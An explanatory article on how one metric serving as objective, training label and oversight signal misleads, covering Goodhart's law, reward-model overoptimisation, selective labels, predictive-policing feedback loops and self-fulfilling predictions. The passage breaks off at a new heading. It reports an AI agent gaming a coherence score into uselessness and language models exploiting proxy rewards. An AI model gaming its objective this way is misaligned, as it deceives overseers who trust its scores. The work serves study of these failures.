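# Metrics that serve as objective, training label and oversight signal in AI-assisted decisions: what an audit can check

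## How can one metric be an objective, a training label and an oversight signal at once?

Courts, hospitals, schools and welfare agencies use statistical models to help decide whom to detain, treat, support or investigate. An AI-assisted decision system consists of a model's prediction or score and the people and rules that turn it into a decision about a case. The model can be a short regression formula or a large language model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists uses including hospital sepsis alarms, benefit fraud detection and pretrial risk scores, which courts used in areas where more than 60% of the US population lived, by a 2019 count. According to the paper, developers judge most of these systems by predictive accuracy, and nobody has to answer for whether patients, defendants or claimants end up better off.

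*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines a metric as a mathematical function that quantifies some criterion of evaluation. Accuracy is one example. Organisations tend to use one metric for several purposes. The number that staff or software try to raise may also be the outcome that the model learns to predict, or the figure that managers and regulators use to check for problems, and sometimes it is all three.

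A hypothetical benefits office receives 20,000 claims a year and has enough officers to check 1,000 of them. A model scores each claim by how likely a check is to find an overpayment, and the officers check the 1,000 highest-scoring claims. The model learned from past checks, which officers recorded as "overpayment found" or "no overpayment found". The office's goal for the year is to find more overpayments per check, and the manager reports that same rate to the board as proof that the system works.

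### From a goal to a label

The office exists to pay each claimant the right amount. This is its target construct, which is what an organisation wants to know or improve but often cannot observe directly. The database doesn't record the right amount, so the office uses overpayments as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target construct. To train the model, it uses a still narrower measure, "overpayment found", as the label, which is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.

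Each step leaves out some wrong payments. Measuring overpayments instead of right amounts leaves out every claimant who was paid too little. Counting only the overpayments found leaves out those an officer missed and any among the 19,000 claims nobody checked. Researchers use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision, such as which claims to check, determines which outcomes anyone gets to see. The label can also include overpayments that never happened, if an officer misread the rules.

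*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) draws these steps as a causal diagram, with one node for the unobserved target and another for the proxy in the data. The cost of medical care stands in for medical need, re-arrest for recidivism, and a supervisor's review for job performance. A person and a model can therefore assess different things in the same case. The physician considers the patient's illness, perhaps with a fresh test result that the model never receives, while the model estimates the cost of care.

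Liu and colleagues attribute the use of cost as a stand-in for medical need to the available records rather than to carelessness, since much of the data in health care exists to support insurance billing. The choice of measure can also change during a project. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, observed a company whose business team wanted better "leads", potential customers to pass on to dealers. The data scientists first tried to match leads with the dealers likely to finance them, and later sorted leads into those above and below a cut-off of 500. Passi and Barocas call this a negotiated translation. The company had no settled definition of a good lead to measure, and the definition changed along with the data.

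### Three roles for one number

An objective is the quantity that a model, a team or a company is under pressure to raise or lower. In the office, the metric is an objective for both the model, which is trained until its scores fit the past records, and the staff, who aim for more finds per check. The pressure is the same whether or not the number still measures anything useful. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that was assigned to make the groups in a classification scheme more coherent. The agent raised the coherence score by making more and finer groups, until those at the deep levels held single items and nobody could use the scheme. Engineers had to add a limit on the number of levels and an additional measure.

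The model is trained on the label, with each past check supplying one example. Its score for a new claim estimates the probability that an officer would write "overpayment found". The oversight signal is a number that managers, auditors or regulators read to judge whether a system works acceptably.

A metric that holds at least two of these roles is a multi-role metric. The office's find rate holds all three, and a little arithmetic shows how tightly they fit together. Write yᵢ = 1 if the officer who checks claim i records an overpayment, and yᵢ = 0 if not. Then

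find rate = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₁₀₀₀) / 1,000

The individual entries yᵢ are the labels, and their average is both the objective and the oversight signal. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 checks end in a find. The model then trains on 300 positive and 700 negative examples, the staff have a rate of 30% to beat next year, and the board sees a rate of 30% in its report. If the scores are accurate, so that claims with a score of 0.3 yield a find three times in ten, the manager can forecast the board's figure before the first check by averaging the scores of the 1,000 claims on the list. If the reported figure matches the forecast, the board learns that the model predicts officers' entries well, but it learns nothing about the right amount, which isn't in the formula.

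### Why organisations combine the roles

Speed is one good reason to rely on a single metric. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a handbook for engineering teams, advises them to choose a single number. It compares a classifier that has 95% precision (the share of flagged items that deserve the flag) and 90% recall (the share of deserving items that get one) with another that has 98% precision and 85% recall. Neither is plainly better, and comparisons like this will hold up a team with dozens of ideas to try. On the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, the first classifier scores higher, at 92.4% against 91.0%. A single score also lets the team detect gains of a tenth of a percentage point, which add up but are too small for anyone to notice by using the product. Google's course material for developers gives similar advice, though it adds separate goals that a model has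 to meet to be acceptable at all.

Using each check's result for all three purposes also saves officers' time, because a check takes just as long whatever the office does with the result. Extra measurement burdens the people being measured, too. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed a data scientist at an online maths tutoring platform who often lacked good test scores. The data scientist would not have recommended more testing even where it was possible, because every test takes time out of a crowded school calendar. In the benefits office, additional checks would mean asking for documents from people who may have done nothing wrong.

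Sharing one metric is also fairer to the staff. Behn writes in *Why Measure Performance* (2003) that public managers fear outsiders will use performance data to criticise them for missing objectives they were never pursuing. The officers could reasonably complain if the board judged the office by a number that nobody had asked them to improve. Using the same number as both the objective and the oversight signal removes that complaint.

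Behn still argues against relying on a single measure. He lists eight purposes for measuring performance, including motivating people, evaluating the agency and promoting it, and argues that these need different data. To motivate people, managers need quick figures on what those people produce themselves. To evaluate an agency, they need several measures compared with several standards, including outcomes that can arrive years later and depend on much besides the agency. To promote it, they need measures of what the public notices. A motor vehicle department's mission is road safety, for example, but most citizens care about how long they wait in line. Behn also expects people to use almost any performance measure to evaluate an agency, whatever its designers intended. A metric can therefore take on several roles without anyone deciding that it should, as when a manager copies a team's working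 figure onto a slide for the board.

### What goes missing

Using the find rate for all three purposes leaves the office without a second measure that could differ from it. If the find rate climbs from 20% to 30%, the model may have become better at picking out serious errors. But officers may instead have begun to count a £2 rounding difference as an overpayment, or the list may have filled up with claims whose errors are small and easy to prove. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people use it as a target.) The board cannot tell which of these happened from the rate alone. If it also received an outside estimate of the money wrongly paid across all 20,000 claims, and that estimate stayed flat while the find rate rose, the board would have a reason to investigate.

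Engineers face a small version of this problem. They tune a model on one set of data and keep another, the test set, for evaluation only. Ng writes that a team may look at its test score every week, but once it uses that score to make any decision, even to return to last week's version, the score is no longer an unbiased estimate. His case for a single metric also depends on people judging the classifiers independently of it. When classifier A scores higher but the team believes B is better for the product, he takes that as a sign that the metric may need to change. In his example, the more accurate detector of cat pictures lets through the occasional pornographic image, which someone has to look at the pictures to notice. The benefits office has adopted a single metric but has nobody who examines the decisions themselves.

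In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) deliberately compared an index with educators' ratings. The index, which runs from −1 to +1, measures how well an AI tutor's teaching choices suit a given learner. They ran a leading model through 2,000 written learner scenarios, then trained an open-weights model (one whose internal parameters anyone can download) to correct the cases with the weakest scores. On the corrected cases, the index rose from +0.05 to +0.42, but the average rating from 31 trained educators, who rated the outputs blind, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Ratings of unmodified control cases did not change. The retrained model had settled on repeating the single best-scoring choice through a whole sequence of activities. The educators saw this repetition, which the index rewarded because it scored each choice separately.

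Judged by the index alone, that project would have counted as a success. It is a single preprint about tutoring, with an index that the researchers designed themselves, so it cannot show how often an index and educators' ratings disagree in this way. The learners were also fictional, so the educators' ratings are a proxy too, though they were enough to signal a possible problem.

Checking a metric against another proxy helps only if the two have different weaknesses. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of COMPAS, a risk score in the US justice system that defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would likely correlate with those of other models that also count arrests. This agreement would be falsely reassuring, because all of these models miss crimes that lead to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people.

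### Audits and construct validity

People often look to an audit for the second reading. In an audit, someone systematically compares a system, or its operators' claims about it, with stated criteria and reports the result. Some writers use the word more loosely. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026), a paper on attempts to win mentions in AI-written answers, calls any party that conducts measurements an auditor. In an internal audit, the organisation's own employees examine the system, preferably employees who did not build it and whose targets do not depend on it. In a commissioned audit, the organisation hires outsiders and usually negotiates with them what they will examine and which records they will see. In a regulatory audit, a public authority uses its legal powers to examine the system or order an examination.

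An audit, like a metric, can measure the wrong thing. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) considers a predictive algorithm valid when it predicts the quantity people think it predicts, and applies the same standard to audits, which are valid when they evaluate the quantity people want to audit. An auditor who recounts the office's 300 finds and gets 300 has confirmed the count, but hasn't checked its construct validity, which here means how closely the number of finds relates to paying people the right amount.

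Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the target construct. Social scientists distinguish it from reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but wrong. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it from several kinds of evidence. These include whether the measure covers the whole construct, whether it agrees with other well-tested measures of the same construct, and whether it correlates with things it should be unrelated to.

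Several of the 15 data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed in 2023 held to firm cut-offs for predictive performance but were more flexible about validity, accepting flaws when that made a model simpler or cheaper. One required an AU-ROC of 0.7 for a project to go ahead (AU-ROC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The interviewees all worked in education or health care and came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the study cannot show how common this habit is. But the researchers' explanation, that predictive performance fits into one number while validity does not, would apply in many other settings.

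In a real example that Jacobs and Wallach take from a Human Rights Watch report, the British benefits system Universal Credit used a measure that failed in this way. It calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a rolling one-month window. A worker earning £1,000 a month who was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose money she was due. If the invented office used the same rule, an officer who checked such a claim would record an overpayment where there was none. The model would learn that claimants paid near the end of the month are worth checking, and would put more of them on the list. The find rate would rise, the staff would beat their target, and the board would see its best figure in years.

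## Why does optimising a metric change what it tells you?

In the benefits office, the wage rule would have made the find rate unreliable even if nobody had tried to raise it. Other measures are sound at first but become unreliable because people act on them. In the late twentieth century, an economist, a social scientist and an anthropologist described slightly different versions of this problem.

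### From the money supply to university audits

Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls the episode behind the law named after him. The Bank of England asked him whether the amount of money held by people and firms in the UK could be predicted from national income and interest rates. His estimates, which the Bank published in 1970, showed a fairly stable relationship. The Bank used them as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let it control the money supply through interest rates alone. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, quotes a follow-up paper's conclusion that such equations were accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

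The limits were removed in 1971. By 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, had grown far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the unexplained growth to banks competing for deposits by offering higher rates. Eventually some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money again, and those deposits counted as broad money. The equation for M1, a narrower measure of money, continued to work.

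Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure almost always involved the measure that the central bank had picked as its main indicator. He joked in a footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) points out that this warning is about real regularities, not chance correlations. A regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected, as Goodhart's depended on lending limits that were abolished partly because of it.

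In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In Chicago, one of his examples, elaborate safeguards protected the vote count and very few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

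The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *Building less-flawed metrics*, Keith Hoskin had already said much the same thing. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* describes how Strathern saw audit change both researchers and managers. Researchers whose livelihood depends on publications and citations adjust their idea of good work to match those measures, and managers who once judged research by reading it come to judge it by the counts.

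### Four mechanisms

Strathern's sentence doesn't explain how optimising a metric makes it less informative, and it makes that outcome sound inevitable. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest variant of Goodhart's law regressional. Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose the benefits office tests 50 equally good versions of its model on 100 claims each, and every version has a true find rate of 30%. The luckiest version will show a rate of about 40%. If the office installs that version, the rate will fall back to about 30%. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

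In the extremal mechanism, selection reaches cases unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship. The office's model may have learned that claims with more changes of income contain more errors, which is true for claimants with up to five changes a year. It then puts people with fifty changes at the top of the list. These are agency workers whose employers report their pay automatically every week, and their payments are mostly correct. In this example, the cases themselves are different at the extremes. In others, the measuring instrument becomes inaccurate there, as with the wind gauges Manheim and Garrabrant mention, which read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit.

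The causal mechanism can occur without extreme cases or statistical mistakes. Claims with complete paperwork may well contain fewer errors, because organised people keep their documents and also report changes on time. If the office responds by chasing every claimant for missing papers, it will get complete files with the same errors, and completeness will no longer be a sign of a correct claim.

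Adversarial failures come from other people pursuing their own goals. Campbell describes American police departments whose superiors judged them by the proportion of crimes they solved. Some officers delayed recording a complaint until they had solved it. Prosecutors also gave burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which improved the figures, and the sociologist whom Campbell cites believed that many confessed to crimes they had not committed. The figures became less accurate and justice got worse, and Campbell's law predicts both.

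The remedy depends on which mechanism is at work. Testing each version of the model on 10,000 claims would remove nearly all the luck, but a larger sample does nothing about officers who hold back their entries.

### What a high score is worth

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to calculate. Let G be a case's value on the target construct (the goal, for short), and let M be its score on the proxy. Then

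M = G + ξ

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. Assume that G and ξ are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A case comes in with a score of 4. Its G could be 4 with no error, or 3 with an error of 1, or 1 with an error of 3. The likelihood of each value of G is proportional to

exp(−G²/2) × exp(−(4 − G)²/2) = exp(−(G − 2)² − 4)

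This peaks at G = 2 and falls away equally on both sides, so the expected G is 2 and the expected error is the other half of the score. More generally, the expected G is M multiplied by the goal's share of the total variance. If the error had a standard deviation of only 0.5, the expected G for a score of 4 would be 3.2.

A metric can keep working as an objective while it gets steadily worse as an oversight signal. M is still useful for choosing which cases to work on, because each extra point of M brings half a point of G on average. But a manager who reads M as a measure of G will overestimate G by an average of 1 point at M = 2, 2 points at M = 4 and 3 points at M = 6, so the error grows as the selection gets stricter. M also becomes a poor guide to differences among the chosen cases. Its correlation with G is 0.71 across all cases, but only 0.27 among those that score 4 or more, which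 is about one case in 430.

### Why the largest errors matter most

This fairly reassuring result depends on the bell curve, under which very large errors hardly ever happen. Real errors can have "heavy tails", meaning that huge ones are rare but not negligible. A typing slip can add two zeros to somebody's income. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens under several distributions when someone keeps only the cases above an ever higher threshold of M. Except in one worst-case example, they assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and worked through two particular kinds of dependence. The outcomes vary a great deal:

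| Goal G | Error ξ | Expected G as the threshold on M rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of G | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent of G | Rises, then stays level |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent of G | Rises, then falls back to the average of all cases |
| Exponential | Power law, with large errors where G is small | Ends up near 0, its lowest possible value |

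Expected G levels off in the exponential case because, with exponential errors, each further step of a given size cuts the chance of a larger error by the same factor. Once the threshold is above 1, every case needs some error to pass. Raising the threshold further then cuts every case's chance of passing by the same factor, whether its G is 0.2 or 0.9, so the mix of cases that pass stays the same. With an average error of 0.2, expected G stays at about 0.81 however strict the selection becomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law because further selection is useless but does no damage.

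Under a power law, the chance of an error larger than x shrinks only as some power of x. In one of the versions they plot, it shrinks as x to the power −2.5. With the threshold at 2, a case with G = 1 needs an error of 1 to pass and a case with G = 0 needs an error of 2, so the better case is 5.7 times as likely to pass. With the threshold at 101, the two cases need errors of 100 and 101, and the better case is only 2.5% more likely to pass. Whether a case passes then depends almost entirely on the size of its error, and the expected G of the cases that pass falls back towards 0.5, which is what the office would get by picking claims at random.

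If the error is independent of the goal G, selecting on the metric M cannot do worse on average than choosing at random, because a higher G can only help a case over the threshold. Selection can do worse only if the error depends on G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, but has its heaviest tail where G is most negative. Strict selection on M then picks arbitrarily bad cases. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors go with small values of G, and the expected G of the selected cases falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the tail is lighter, which is the opposite of what one would expect from examples where the error is independent of G.

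Majka and El-Mhamdi also consider a goal and an error that are normally distributed and correlated. As long as the goal varies more than the error, G keeps rising with the threshold, even though its correlation with M approaches zero among the selected cases. They call this benign. If the error varies more than the goal, G can fall instead. For example, if G has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of M lowers the expected G by a quarter of a point, even without a heavy tail. This could happen at the benefits office if serious overpayments were much harder to prove than trivial ones.

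(The two papers use the word "strong" differently. In 2024 it meant that M and G become negatively correlated among the selected cases, which happens in the power-law row of the table. In 2025 it means that G goes to its minimum, which happens only in the last row.)

For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no smaller a fraction of cases than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between M and G across all cases. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 supports selecting the top 49%, and a correlation of 0.99 supports the top 14%. The benefits office checks 5% of its claims, so it would need a correlation of about 0.9988. For normal errors they give a different criterion, under which a correlation of 0.99 is good enough for selecting as few as roughly one case in 50 billion. A correlation coefficient alone is therefore weak evidence that selecting on a score is safe. The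 heavy-tailed rule is rough, and it can be far too cautious if the goal is also heavy-tailed. When the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, M remains an excellent guide however small the fraction selected.

### Experiments with reward models

Developers of language models routinely optimise a proxy of this kind. They ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a "reward model" to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards. Checking at every stage what people really think would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those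 labels, then optimised against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, using the square root of a standard statistical distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With d for this quantity, the gold score followed

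best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The proxy score kept climbing past the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, which is a better test than fitting a curve to points already in hand. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the damage, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model only had the effect of stopping earlier, and the researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings.

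Normal, independent noise cannot explain these curves, because under that model G never falls as M rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the language model keeps adding words long after they stop helping. The researchers expected no adversarial effects because they considered their GPT-3 models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

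Later work has extended the result more than it has overturned it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines newer methods that train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It reports that these methods also over-optimise, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them too when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

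Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed something that the 2022 experiments had left vague: how far it is worth optimising against a proxy trained on a given amount of data. They argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log C, K)

where C is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds log C, more optimisation brings no further gain at best, and may start to exploit the proxy's mistakes. Extra data help only slowly. If the gain were simply proportional to √log C, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%.

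Their experiments covered that same range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula fitted the best gold scores well (R² between 0.95 and 0.99), while growth in proportion to C fitted badly. For the smallest proxy, though, log C fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The researchers reweighted a fixed pool of answers instead of retraining the language model, and their gold standard was again a model. None of these experiments measured the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want, which Gao and colleagues had named as their main limitation.

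### When is it simply good engineering?

Much of the evidence supports the objection that these problems come from bad proxies and that optimising a good one is useful. In the reward-model experiments, early optimisation improved the gold score. Moderate selection helps in each of the independent cases in the table. Even in Goodhart's own example, the equation for M1 held up.

The reply is right under certain conditions. The metric's errors must have lighter tails than the goal, or at least be small and well-behaved over the range that matters. They must also not be largest where the goal is worst. Selection must be limited to the kinds of cases for which someone has compared the metric with the goal. Acting on the metric must not change how it relates to the goal, which is doubtful when a system's predictions alter the outcomes it predicts. And nobody who benefits from a high number should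 be able to influence it. A machine that reads postcodes on envelopes nearly meets all these conditions. Few people gain from a misread postcode, people don't change their handwriting because of the machine, and wrongly sorted letters tend to come back. The benefits office fails the last condition as soon as it gives its officers a target for finds, because the officers write the entries.

A high correlation in past data doesn't guarantee that a metric is safe to optimise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose user gradually comes to like whatever the system has shown them. The designers' metric underestimated how quickly this happens, but across 100,000 possible settings of the system it still had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The best setting scored 56,539 on true satisfaction, while the setting with the highest metric scored 986. El-Mhamdi and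 Hoang don't treat this toy example as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a proxy can be good on average and terrible at the setting an optimiser would choose.

It is hard to find out whether the conditions hold. Gao and colleagues could see where to stop because they had the gold score. From the proxy score alone, they would have had reason to continue. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that people in real settings can observe neither G nor ξ. The office could ask an experienced officer to recheck a random sample of claims, but heavy tails are easy to miss in a small sample. Suppose one claim in 1,000, or 20 in all, contains a wildly wrong figure that sends its score to the top. A random recheck of 200 claims has about an 80% chance of missing all 20, though all of them would be among the 1,000 claims on the officers' list.

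## What happens when a system's decisions produce the labels it is judged by?

A recheck can correct what an officer wrote about a claim, but 19,000 of the office's 20,000 claims have nothing to recheck because the office, guided partly by its model, chose not to look at them. Decisions can determine which cases get a label. They can also steer later checks towards the places where earlier checks found something, or change the outcome the model was supposed to predict. These problems often occur together but need different fixes.

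### Cases without a label

The board's figure is 30% however many overpayments the office missed. If 1% of the unchecked claims contain an overpayment, the office missed 190, and the 300 it found are 61% of all overpayments. If 10% do, it missed 1,900, and the 300 are 14%.

Bail is the usual example of selective labels. As *The Selective Labels Problem* explains, a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if a judge releases that defendant. This matters more because judges also use information that the model lacks. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases the 60 whose relatives came to court, and 6 of them miss their next hearing, so the model learns a failure rate of 10% for this record. If 16 of the 40 jailed defendants would also have missed their hearings, the true rate is 22%. A court that released everyone with this record on the model's advice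 would see more than twice the failures it expected. Testing the model on past cases would not reveal the error, because the test data also come only from people whom judges released.

Researchers can recover some of the missing evidence because some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a stricter colleague releases 80 of 100 similar ones. An analyst can use the model to select 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, since the outcomes of all 90 are known, and compare the failures among the remaining 80 with those among the stricter judge's 80. The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar cases, and it can't evaluate a model's recommendations to release people whom every judge detains.

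*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes treating the experts' shared decision in those unanimous cases as a label and adding it to the data. This makes sense if the experts agree because they know something, but if they share a prejudice, the model will learn it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) welcomes more recent statistical work that gives evaluation under selective labels a firmer basis and tests it in a criminal justice setting. Every estimate still needs some assumption about how people whose outcomes are not observed resemble those whose outcomes are.

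### Checks that follow earlier finds

Labels are often missing for the same people year after year, because last year's findings determine who is checked this year. The missing labels would do less damage if they were missing for different people each year.

A simpler version of the benefits office has 10,000 claims in group A and 10,000 in group B. Overpayments affect 5% of the claims in each group, but nobody at the office knows this. The office arbitrarily starts with 600 checks in A and 400 in B, and picks the claims within each group at random. The officers find 30 overpayments in A and 20 in B. Because 60% of the overpayments found were in A, the manager gives A 60% of next year's checks. Next year's checks can be expected to find 30 and 20 again, so each year's data seem to support keeping the same split, even though the two groups have the same overpayment rate.

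At this stage, dividing finds by checks reveals the mistake, since 30 out of 600 and 20 out of 400 are both 5%. But suppose the manager concludes that A is the worse group and sends all 1,000 checks there. The officers find 50 overpayments in A and none in B. Group B no longer has a find rate, so the new checks provide no evidence against the manager's theory. The board sees 50 finds from 1,000 checks under both allocations.

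*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a past find, and its colour shows the area where police made it. Every day the police draw a ball to decide where to go, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they discover a crime. If the urn starts with the office's 30 and 20 finds and the two groups have equal rates, A's share of the visits eventually settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Collecting more data this way doesn't bring the share to 50%.

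If the rates differ even slightly, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the visits. Ensign and colleagues show this for crime rates of 10% and 11%. The shift can take a long time. If the overpayment rate were 5% in A and 5.5% in B, the manager's rule would move only 23 checks to B in the first year. B would have 818 of the 1,000 checks after 20 years and 987 after 50 years.

If only finds mattered and the rates never changed, the office should make all its checks in B, because 1,000 checks there would produce 55 finds instead of 50. But each year it would leave 500 overpayments in A with no chance of discovery, and it wouldn't notice if A's rate doubled. Ensign and colleagues assume a different goal, which is to give each area the same share of police as it has of crime.

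They also ran the urn model on data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for a 2016 study. Lum and Isaac had applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts, to the city's records of drug crime. According to *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, the algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. Most of the drug crimes police had recorded were in those neighbourhoods, although health surveys suggested that drug use was much more widespread. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that the forecasts would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about equal.

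In the urn simulation, the two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls. Estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier area, but its share rose towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days. Adding crimes reported by residents, with equal weight, greatly reduced the error. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, the busier area would then get about 60% of patrols.

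These are simulations, and The Markup (2021) points out that the Oakland study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. PredPol replied in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison. She adds that the loop can start without biased records, because even representative data become unrepresentative once police follow the forecasts and record what they find. The Oakland study is therefore good evidence of what such an algorithm would do with such data, but weak evidence of what PredPol did in any city.

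Residents' crime reports also depend partly on the police. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites a study of 26 large American cities in which 10% more officers per head was associated with a rise of about 1.5% in the reporting rate for household larcenies. He also cites an estimate that people in Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. Ensign and colleagues assume that reports match the true crime rate and warn that their repair may fail if that assumption is wrong.

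The office can correct for this by discarding a larger share of finds from the group it checks more. With 60% of its checks in A, it would ignore 60% of A's finds and 40% of B's, which leaves 12 in each group. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the inputs to PredPol's algorithm this way, its forecasts hovered around the right ratio, though with a lot of noise. But if B gets no checks, it has no finds to filter, so the office would still need to select some claims for checking at random.

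### A prediction that ends the stay

A check by the benefits office does not alter whether last month's payment was right. Many other decisions do alter the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose a patient needs 22 days of rehabilitation after a stroke, and a model predicts 17. Her insurer stops paying on day 17, and she leaves because she can't afford to stay. The database now contains a predicted stay of 17 days and an actual stay of 17 days, so the recorded error is 0. The true error is 5 days, but the 22 days she needed do not appear in any record. (The case of naviHealth, whose staff reportedly had targets based on an algorithm's predictions, raises a similar concern.)

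This is performative prediction: the prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Here the change makes the prediction come true, so it is also self-fulfilling. If the patient had needed only 12 days, she would have gone home on day 12, and the record would show that the model predicted 5 days too many. The insurer's data can therefore reveal predictions that were too long, but not those that were too short.

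Retraining on these data makes the problem worse. Suppose three patients look identical to the model but need 12, 17 and 22 days. Before the insurer used the model, each stayed as long as necessary, and the model learned the average of 17. Now payment always ends on the predicted day, nobody stays longer, and each new version learns from the latest three stays:

| Version | Predicted days | Recorded stays | Average recorded error, in days | Days of care missed, all three patients |
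|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 12, 17, 17 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 12, 15.3, 15.3 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 12, 14.2, 14.2 | 0.7 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 12, 13.5, 13.5 | 0.5 | 12.0 |
| Limit | 12.0 | 12, 12, 12 | 0 | 15.0 |

A manager who monitors the recorded error would see each version do better than the last. In real records, some patients would pay for extra days or win an appeal, and their longer stays would slow the decline. But those stays come from patients with the money or persistence to get them, so they are selective labels too.

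### Performative risk

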